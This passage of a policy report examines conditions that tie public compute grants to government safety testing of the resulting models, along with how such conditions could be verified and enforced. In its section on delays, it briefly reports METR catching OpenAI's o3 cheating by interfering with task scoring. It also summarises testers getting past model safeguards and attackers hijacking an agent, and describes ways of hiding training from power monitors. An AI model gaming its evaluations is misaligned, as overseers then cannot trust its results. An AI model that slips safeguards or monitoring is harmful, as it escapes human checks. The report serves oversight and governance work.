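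Testers usually need two copies of the final model. They use one without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and one with safeguards to test whether those safeguards can be bypassed. CAISI reports that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Compute agreements also need to define "release". Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. A compute agreement could similarly define release as the first use by anyone outside the company. Otherwise, a start-up could supply an untested model to fifty customers by calling it a trial.

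External testers often get only limited access, which makes their work less rigorous. Black-box access lets them send the model questions and read its answers, while white-box access also lets them examine and change its parameters. Grey-box access lies between the two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends grey-box or white-box access for official evaluations. White-box access is particularly important if the developer plans to publish the parameters, because users will then be able to retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Testers should try to do the same before publication.

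The developer should get the full test results, since it has to fix any problems. The funder may need to know only that the test took place and whether the developer must do anything before release. A public summary would help other researchers, but it should leave out instructions for misusing the model.

### Whether a bad result blocks release

The most important choice is what happens if the testers find something dangerous. Under an information-only condition, they tell the developer and perhaps the government, but the developer may still release the model. Under approval regulation, which *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out for frontier AI, a developer may not deploy a model until a regulator certifies it. *Certified Safe* warns that certification is unlikely to succeed unless policymakers start early on writing the requirements a model must meet. *International Agreements on AI Safety*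 mentions a stricter variant, in which the developer must present evidence that the risks are below a set level, which would be a lot to ask of a ten-person start-up.

A reasonable compromise is a standstill, in which the developer agrees not to release the model until the testers report or 30 days have passed, whichever comes first. If the testers find a serious problem of a kind listed in the agreement, the developer must fix it and let them check again. Any other finding is only advisory. The developer then knows its maximum wait in the ordinary case, and the government can stop a release only on grounds that both sides accepted at the start.

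Executive Order 14409 specifies that its section on testing does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. This wouldn't prohibit a compute condition, but an American agency would have to find the authority for one elsewhere.

### A start-up with a million GPU-hours

Suppose a British start-up asks Sovereign AI for 1 million GPU-hours to build a model that finds and repairs security flaws in software. The request would not be unusual, since Sovereign AI lists both cybersecurity tools and frontier models among its applicants' projects. The UK currently has no testing condition, so the terms below are invented.

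The whole allocation would supply about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The start-up could use it all to train a model from scratch, or it could start with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further on computer code. Suppose the downloaded model has 70 billion parameters and its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The start-up uses 200,000 GPU-hours for the extra training that goes into its final model and the rest of its allocation for experiments.

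| | Trained from scratch | Built on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent by the original developer (FLOP) | None | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute added by the start-up (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Over a threshold of 10²⁴ on new compute? | Yes | No |
| Over a threshold of 10²⁴ on total compute? | Yes | Yes |

A threshold on new compute would apply to the model trained from scratch but not to the one built on open weights, even though the latter was trained with nearly five times as much compute in total and is probably more capable. The start-up would have added only about 4 per cent of that compute. Heim and Anderljung recognised in 2022 that adapting an existing model is usually much cheaper than training a new one, so this is a serious gap in any rule based only on the size of an allocation.

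However, counting the total would also require testing when a student spends ten GPU-hours teaching the same model to write better Welsh. The funder could avoid this by testing a model over the total threshold only if the project also adds at least 50,000 GPU-hours or involves a sensitive field. The start-up's model would still be tested because it meets both conditions.

In its application, the start-up names the downloaded model, describes its security and gives a likely release date. UK AISI has two weeks to decide whether the condition applies. It then runs its hacking tests on the downloaded model to get a baseline for later scores.

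The operator provides the first 800,000 GPU-hours in four parts. After each part, the start-up repeats the tests on Isambard-AI and sends in the raw results. Suppose that after 400,000 GPU-hours the model breaks into simulated networks twice as often as the baseline, exceeding the agreed limit. The start-up pauses, moves the parameters to better-protected storage and gets permission to continue. The result also gives UK AISI a couple of months' warning that it will need specialists for the final evaluation.

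In the fifth month, the start-up hands over both copies of its finished model. UK AISI evaluates them for four weeks and finds that the model is much better than the downloaded one at exploiting security flaws, and that a determined user can get past its safeguards in an afternoon. The second finding is on the agreed list of serious problems, so the start-up has to fix the safeguards and have them checked again. For this it has the 200,000 GPU-hours that the operator held back until the evaluation was complete. The start-up then sells access to vetted companies and keeps the parameters private.

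The baseline makes the result fairer to the start-up. Anyone can already download the original model, so blocking the new one for abilities the original also has would achieve little. The testers should focus on what the extra training added and on any safeguards it weakened.

### Testing that happens without the condition

British testing of frontier models is voluntary, and its weaknesses became clear in September 2026. The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The administration dropped its request in October, according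 to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

A condition on AIRR would not have helped with any of these models, because their developers don't depend on British compute. It would give UK AISI a contractual right to test models from British start-ups and universities, and no foreign government could easily interrupt that testing. This gain is modest now but could become important if one of those start-ups grew into a frontier developer.

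In the United States, all five leading developers have voluntary agreements with CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing. Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary arrangement. Officials finished its details in August 2026 but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

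The accord does not commit the companies to government testing. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force that Trump set up afterwards, said in an interview that the group was considering how officials could independently verify companies' safety claims (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Requiring government testing for access to NAIRR would cover the university teams and small companies that these arrangements leave out. Few of them have enough compute to build anything dangerous, so the requirement would make sense only for sensitive fields.

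The EU is the only one of the three with a general legal duty to test. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The developer does the testing or arranges it, although the Commission can also carry out its own evaluation.

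The invented start-up would probably avoid these duties even if it sold its model in the EU, because its total of 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the threshold. Starting from a larger open model would not change much, because Commission guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the start-up's entire allocation. A condition on the AI Factories could close this gap for developers who use public machines.

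California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. These developers must disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but don't have to let the state test anything. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on the largest developers.

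| Arrangement | What brings a model in | Who tests it | Would it cover the start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI agreements | The developer agrees | Government | Only if both sides wanted it |
| CAISI agreements | The developer agrees | Government | Only if both sides wanted it |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of hacking ability, if the developer takes part | Government | Possibly |
| White House accord | The developer signed it | The company and its auditor | No |
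| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | The developer, with Commission oversight | Probably not |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer | No |

The state laws may not last because, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a draft federal bill from June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws. Depending on how Congress worded the law, a testing condition in a state's own compute programme, such as Empire AI, might survive, since American courts often treat a state that is spending its own money differently from one that is regulating.

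### Whether the testers could cope

CAISI would struggle to take on much more work. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The government has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

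CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between its creation in 2023 and May 2026, or roughly 16 a year. Even if only one in 20 of the NAIRR pilot's 900 or so teams and educators needed a full evaluation, CAISI would have about 45 models to test, which would take nearly three years at that rate. It would also have to test some of them before frontier models that are almost certainly more dangerous.

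The funder could limit the condition to sensitive work. Two or three of Sovereign AI's first six start-up awards involved such work, and UK AISI could probably examine those. The developers can run the short tests themselves. The funder could also set aside 1 per cent of each large allocation for testing. For a million GPU-hours, that is 10,000 GPU-hours, worth about $27,000 to $45,000 at October 2026 rental prices. Finding enough specialists in biology and hacking is harder than supplying computing time, because the UK government has already promised UK AISI dedicated access to public compute.

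Outside assessors could also help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers they would assess. The Federation's earlier memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, argues for a much larger CAISI with its own secure computers. The two ideas are compatible, but contracting with research centres would be quicker.

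### Delay and unreliable tests

A 30-day wait would take up about a sixth of a six-month project, but other testers' experience suggests that a thorough evaluation can't be much shorter. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had about three weeks with an early version of OpenAI's o3 and considered this a relatively short time. It still caught the model cheating on some tasks by interfering with their scoring.

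Other tests have found problems that developers could fix quickly. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A start-up with few security staff might benefit more from such help than a large developer, and for some start-ups the help could be worth the delay.

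Safeguard tests are also taking longer as the safeguards improve. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. This is encouraging, but a short test may pass a model whose safeguards a patient attacker could defeat. A funder should therefore treat a clean result only as evidence that the testers found nothing in the time they had.

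It is less clear what result should count as a failure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, Khan (2026) finds that most of the measurement methods, thresholds and qualified assessors for frontier testing do not exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the head of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes.

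These are good reasons not to let a single score block a release, but weaker reasons not to test at all, because a funder can learn from an imperfect test if the only consequence is a conversation with the developer. The funder could start with information-only tests, then introduce a standstill for the kinds of result that prove reliable.

### Confidentiality and open release

Developers have good reason to worry about who will see their models. Under Executive Order 14409, access must come with suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. A compute agreement could include the same rules.

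The UK would also need a rule that UK AISI sends Sovereign AI only the outcome of a company's tests, because Sovereign AI may invest in some of the companies it supports. If it saw the detailed results, it would learn about a model's weaknesses before other investors and could use that knowledge to argue for a lower price.

Too much secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether officials have interfered with test findings. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. Some critics fear that officials closer to the White House could soften findings to please the industry. A short public summary of each test, written by the testers rather than the funder, would make interference easier to notice.

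A testing condition is hardest to reconcile with programmes that require open release, such as NAIRR. If a model failed a safety test, the condition would have to override the duty to publish until the team had fixed the problem. For some hazards, no fix would remain effective after the model was published.

In that case the funder could host the model itself. Heim and Anderljung proposed that public compute programmes run models on their own machines and let researchers use them over the internet, an arrangement called structured access. The host could watch for suspicious use and block particular outputs, such as any molecule above a set level of predicted toxicity. They also suggested limiting riskier models to researchers who apply for access. Other scientists could still check the team's results, although most couldn't examine the model's parameters. Somebody would also have to pay for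 the hosting after the original allocation ran out.

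## Checking and enforcing conditions after the compute is used

A funder that hosts a finished model can still stop people from using it. In most programmes, though, the developer takes the model away. The funder's strongest sanction is then to close the developer's account, which doesn't affect a model stored elsewhere. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is a 20-gigabyte file that fits on a memory stick. The developer can retrain it or sell access to it from any commercial cloud. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for checking rules on large training runs, notes that people can copy a trained model's parameters undetected.

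A developer may copy its model off the state's computer long before its allocation runs out. The University of Bristol does not back up users' files on Isambard-AI and makes users responsible for keeping their own copies. A careful team will therefore store partly trained versions of its model elsewhere from the first week. If the university closed the team's account halfway through training, the team could finish on rented chips.

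A developer that cares only about money will keep a condition as long as:

chance of detection × (value of the compute still to come + other penalties) > gain from breaking the condition

Suppose a start-up has 1 million GPU-hours, worth $2.7 million at the lowest October 2026 rental price, and could gain $500,000 by breaking a promise. If the funder is certain to notice but can only cancel the remaining hours, breaking the promise becomes profitable once the start-up has used about 82 per cent of its allocation. After that, the funder needs other penalties to deter it. If the funder would notice only half the time, breaking the promise becomes profitable at about 63 per cent.

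### What an operator can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* examines what cloud providers already know about their customers. Much of its analysis also applies to public supercomputers.

| What the operator can record | What it shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Names, employers, login locations | Who holds the account | Who else will use the model |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most compute a project could have used | How the user divided it between jobs |
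| Power use and network traffic | Probably whether a large job is training a model or running one | What the model is learning |
| Activity inside each chip | A closer estimate of the operations performed | The purpose of those operations |
| Code, data and settings | Nearly everything about the job | What happens to the model afterwards |

Operators collect most of this information, except the last row, for billing and maintenance. Customers can fake some identity details, but they would find it very hard to alter the record of how many chips they used. That record puts an upper limit on how much computation a team could have done. For example, 1,000 GH200 chips running for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the operator can rule out a much larger run on its machine. The operator can't tell from the total whether the team trained one model or ten small ones,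 and it can't see any training the team did with another provider.

An operator can compare a user's pattern of activity with the purpose the user declared. Large training jobs usually keep many chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet. A start-up that used its research allocation to answer customers' questions would probably show a different pattern, so Bristol could partly enforce its ban on commercial use this way. But a team that promised a protein model and trained a chatbot might show much the same pattern as a team that kept its promise. Similarly, Shavit writes that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminals, and that the two differ at most in the code and data.

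Automatic classifiers are fairly good at recognising AI jobs. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites one that was 95 per cent accurate across ten types of model, but warns that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under controlled conditions. A 5 per cent error rate could also be too high for a regulator. If an operator ran 2,000 jobs a month, the classifier would mislabel about 100 of them, and somebody would have to investigate each one before accusing anyone.

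The largest gap is in checking safety tests. An operator can't confirm that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation without seeing the developer's code or data, and commercial providers normally promise not to look. Confidential computing might solve this. A protected area of the chip runs a job and produces a signed record of it without revealing the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that the technology still needs research before it can be used for official checks, partly because the versions it reviewed did not work across many GPUs. It considers the technology better suited to limited tasks on a single GPU than to a full frontier training run. A safety test of a small model could be such a task, so confidential computing might be ready for checking safety tests before it is ready for checking training runs.

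A public operator can simply require users to run the tests on its machine, in an account that the testing body can read.

### Reconstructing a training run

Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to establish how a developer had trained a model, even if it wanted to hide something. His scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into a chip saves the part of the model in its memory and computes a short digital fingerprint of it. The timing is random so that the developer can't swap in a harmless model beforehand.
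2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. The inspector asks for a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint, repeats parts of the training and compares the results.

If the transcript is genuine, it shows how much compute the developer used and what data it trained on. The developer and inspector could check the transcript on a computer they both trust, so that the inspector never sees the developer's secrets directly.

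Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If a share *q* of a company's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run and inspectors pick *s* chips at random, the chance that they find no evidence is (1 − *q*)ˢ. With evidence on 1 per cent of the chips, 230 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip that holds it. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 770 inspections a year at a company with 100,000 chips to have the same chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. He estimates that catching such runs anywhere in the world would take about 230 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

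Those numbers are for companies that own their chips. A public operator already controls the machine, so it could save the fingerprints itself and check only the transcripts.

The weak point of this kind of replay is the training transcript. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later researchers showed a cheat can construct one that passes with less work than honest training would take. *Training Witnesses* (Liu, 2026) combines occasional replays with quick fingerprints of how the model behaves during training. Liu tested the method on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and reports little extra work for the developer. Those models are tiny by frontier standards but close to what many users of public compute train. The method can also be used to check whether a particular piece of data was in the training set, so a funder could use it to check a biology team's promise to leave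 out data on dangerous viruses.

Other researchers have tried to detect training from electricity use, which an operator can't easily fake. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that measured how often such methods raise false alarms. By November, several relevant experiments existed. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second recordings. His method distinguished training from running a model and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on previously unseen models.

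*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested five ways of disguising forbidden training. Its monitor first learned what permitted work looked like, then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training, disguised or not. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but at that rate, putting a monitor on each of Isambard-AI's chips would produce about 600 false alarms an hour. The monitor can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning what permitted work looks like.

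Measuring a whole building's power use is more practical. Using simulated data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise was to wildly vary the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that training an equally good model took roughly two to four times as much compute.

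These methods would help most if a government wanted to know whether a company was training in its own data centre. But an ordinary compute agreement gives a funder no right to install a meter there. A meter would also show only that the company was training something, not whether it had started from the publicly funded model.

A funder can use a digital fingerprint to check that a company released the same model it submitted for testing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements about a model's data, code and training, each of which applies only to one exact file. A mismatch between the fingerprints of the tested and released models shows that the company changed something after the test, but not whether the change mattered.

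People may notice breaches that technical checks miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, says determined cheats could probably get around technical checks until research improves them. It describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, although they depend on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. In a ten-person start-up, an employee who reports a skipped test would be easy to identify. The funder could at least forbid the company to punish staff for reporting a breach, and give staff a contact outside the company.

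### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies only punish a breach that someone has already found. Releasing compute in stages, a method South Korea used to eliminate whole teams, can also reveal a breach, but only in what the operator examines. Once the last stage is released, the funder loses this leverage unless it has held back some compute hours.

A deposit works even if the developer doesn't want more compute. The company pays a sum, or gets a bank to guarantee it, and recovers it after the test. The company has to prove that it complied, whereas with most other remedies the funder has to prove that it didn't. But companies that need free compute are often short of cash, and a deposit of 10 per cent of the value of 1 million GPU-hours would be $270,000 to $450,000.

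Alternatively, the company could deposit a sealed copy of the final model with the operator, since it trained the model on the operator's machine. The official testers could open the copy if the company refused to cooperate. Bristol acquires no intellectual property rights in users' material, so the agreement would need to give the testers a licence. Some companies would worry about theft or leaks, and the operator would need to store the copy at least as securely as the companies store their own.

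Clawback applies to almost any breach, but the funder has to discover the breach, put a value on it and collect the money. The company received GPU-hours rather than cash, so it may not have the money to pay. A funder could accept shares or a royalty instead, but it would then profit if the model succeeded, even though the company had failed to have it tested.

Some duties continue long after training. For example, a company might have to report any serious retraining of the model for three years and pass the same duty on to anyone who gets the parameters. The agreement has to specify which later models count. A model that starts from the funded parameters clearly does, but a new model trained on the old one's answers is harder to classify because it may share none of the original parameters, in which case comparing the two files would not reveal the connection.

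An audit right helps the funder detect breaches of those duties. According to the excerpt published by the University of Bristol, UKRI can inspect financial records connected with its grant to the university. For an AI company, release logs, test results and model fingerprints would be more useful than invoices. The right must also cover the company's contractors, as NIH learned when EcoHealth could not produce notebooks held in Wuhan. Someone must also pay for an auditor who understands the records.

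Debarment requires the funder to keep a list and check it, and a founder can avoid a ban on one company by registering another. The Isambard-AI grant avoids this problem by applying a rule to a person: UKRI will not consider a further application from the named grant holder while that person's final report is overdue. A compute funder could likewise attach unfinished duties to the founders, so that the duties still apply when they start another company.

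A cheaper option is for the funder to publish a register of promised tests, with their deadlines and whether each took place. Investors and large customers might ask about a missed test, but a buyer that wanted a model for writing malware would not care. NIH's experience suggests that delaying the next payment works even if nobody is publicly named.

Legal penalties are more severe but apply to fewer cases. Breaking a contract is not normally a crime. A founder who agreed to a test while already planning to refuse it might have committed fraud, but one who changed his mind later probably has not, and a prosecutor would have to prove what he intended when he agreed. Bristol's terms also require users to cover the university's costs if someone else sues it over their use of the machine. That could be expensive for a user whose model caused harm, if a court accepted that the harm resulted from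 using the machine.

The remedies hold up very differently when the company changes.

| Remedy | The company is sold | The company fails | The company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The operator can pause until the new owner accepts the terms | The unused hours go to others | The operator can still close the account |
| Deposit | The funder still holds it | Probably safe if the funder holds it separately | Little changes |
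| Clawback | The claim normally stays with the company | The funder usually joins the other unpaid creditors | A foreign court may have to help collect |
| Continuing duties | A buyer of the shares gets a company that is still bound; a buyer of only the model may not be | Whoever winds up the company may sell the model | The duties remain but are harder to enforce |
| Audit rights | They stay with the company, which may no longer have the model | Staff leave and records disappear | The auditor may need local help |
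| Debarment | A related company might apply instead | Useless unless it covers the founders | It matters little to a company that has left |
| Publicity | Buyers can find out about the breach | It mainly affects the founders | The information is still available |
| Criminal penalties | Individuals remain responsible for their own fraud | The same | Prosecutors may need another country's cooperation |

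The most dangerous gap is the sale of a model without the company that developed it. The agreement should forbid the company to transfer the parameters until the buyer has signed up to the same duties, and should require the company to give notice of a takeover. Bristol has to tell UKRI about changes in ownership that affect its eligibility for the grant, but such a term would be more useful for start-ups, which change hands far more often than universities.

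The published terms describe what operators may do, but not how often they do it. The ACCESS policy, for example, gives no cases of users losing access, so it is weak evidence that an operator would cut off a user over the safety of a model.

### A start-up that refuses its test

Suppose a British start-up gets 500,000 GPU-hours to train a model that writes software, and promises to give UK AISI four weeks with the finished model before release. It finishes training in the sixth month and copies the parameters to a commercial cloud. A customer then offers $900,000 if the service can start on Monday, and on Friday the company tells the funder that there will be no test.

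If the funder can only suspend access, it would be closing an account that the company no longer needs. It could sue, but English courts usually award money to compensate for a loss, and the funder would struggle to say what it had lost by not receiving a test. An injunction delaying the release would be much more useful, but officials would have to find lawyers over the weekend and persuade a judge to hold up a product that nobody has shown to be dangerous. If the company published the parameters before the hearing, no court order could recall the copies.

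Now suppose the original agreement had included stronger terms. The operator would have held back 50,000 of the GPU-hours, and the company would have paid a $150,000 deposit and agreed to repay the rental value of the compute it had used if it refused the test.

| Cost of refusing | Amount at $2.74 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 50,000 GPU-hours held back | $137,000 |
| Deposit | $150,000 |
| Repayment for 450,000 GPU-hours | $1,233,000 |
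| Total | $1,520,000 |

The first two costs total $287,000, so they would not deter the company from taking the $900,000. The repayment could, if the company expects the funder to pursue it. A nearly bankrupt start-up may take the risk anyway because it has little money to lose.

Under the test the UK Supreme Court set in *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), a repayment clause is an unenforceable penalty if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to the state's legitimate interest. A clause that makes the developer repay the value of compute it received in exchange for a promise would probably be enforceable, but one that demands ten times that value probably would not.

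The agreement should also make refusing checks a breach. Shavit compares a developer that refuses checks to a company that refuses a financial audit, and treats the refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues suggest defining it as a procedural violation. Treating refusal as a procedural violation is fairer in a compute contract, because the start-up may have refused only in order to win a customer. It is also easier to enforce, because the funder does not have to prove anything about the model.

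If the operator had kept a sealed copy of the model, UK AISI could still run the test. The results would arrive after the launch, so they couldn't prevent the first few weeks of misuse. But officials could warn customers, and the company would gain much less by refusing. Of the terms described here, only the sealed copy allows the model to be tested without the company's help.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

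An American agency can't attach whatever conditions it likes, even if the recipient agrees to them. One federal programme funded work against HIV and AIDS abroad, but only by groups that adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that this requirement violated the groups' freedom of speech. Congress may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

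A duty to test the funded model and report the results would probably be within the compute programme, but a duty for the company's founder to endorse the government's AI policy would not. Conditions on what a model may say are harder to judge, because courts have not settled how far free-speech protection extends to a model's output. An agency would be safer requiring tests of a narrow ability, such as writing malicious software, than requiring that the model's output express acceptable political opinions. A three-year duty on retrained versions of the funded model would still be clearly connected to the programme.

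Harvard's dispute with the Trump administration shows how courts may treat penalties. In April 2025 the government froze about $2.2 billion in research funding after the university rejected demands concerning its governance, hiring, admissions and range of political views. In September a federal judge ruled for Harvard, finding that the government had violated the university's free-speech rights and had not followed the procedure Congress requires before an agency cuts funding over discrimination. The government appealed in December.

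An agency could more easily justify removing a university's compute because one of its laboratories skipped a promised test, since the penalty would be for breaking the compute agreement. But the agency should state in advance that the whole university is responsible, and give it notice and a chance to respond. If the agency used a missed test as an excuse to punish a university for its opinions, it would have much the same problem as the administration had with Harvard.

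### Subsidy rules in the UK and the EU

Free compute given to a company can count as a subsidy. Bristol's terms require users to comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. Under the Act, a subsidy should change what the recipient does and be proportionate to its purpose. A well-chosen condition fits these principles because it increases the public benefit from the same amount of support.

The Act also gives public bodies a right to recover a subsidy that a company used for the wrong purpose. This would help if a start-up received GPU-hours for a medical model and trained an advertising model instead. The right's use is much less clear if the company trained the medical model and then refused to have it tested, because the company did use the compute as promised. The funder therefore needs its own repayment clause.

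The Act generally prohibits authorities from making a subsidy depend on using British goods or services instead of imports. A funder that wants a company to store its model safely after training should therefore specify the level of security rather than insist on a British cloud provider.

EU law similarly protects the single market. A 2014 regulation, the general block exemption, lets governments give many kinds of aid without the European Commission's advance approval. It does not cover aid that stops a company from exploiting its research results in other member states. Denmark could not rely on the exemption if it gave a start-up national compute on the condition that the resulting model not be launched in Poland. A requirement to test the model before launching it anywhere would be easier to defend because it would treat both countries alike.

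Subsidy rules can also make a funder's threat to demand repayment more believable. To apply its funding caps, UKRI has to value the compute it gives to companies, so it already has a figure from which to calculate a repayment. Under British and EU rules, waiving a debt owed to the state can itself be a subsidy, so an official who wanted to excuse a promising start-up for skipping its test might first have to show that the waiver was lawful.
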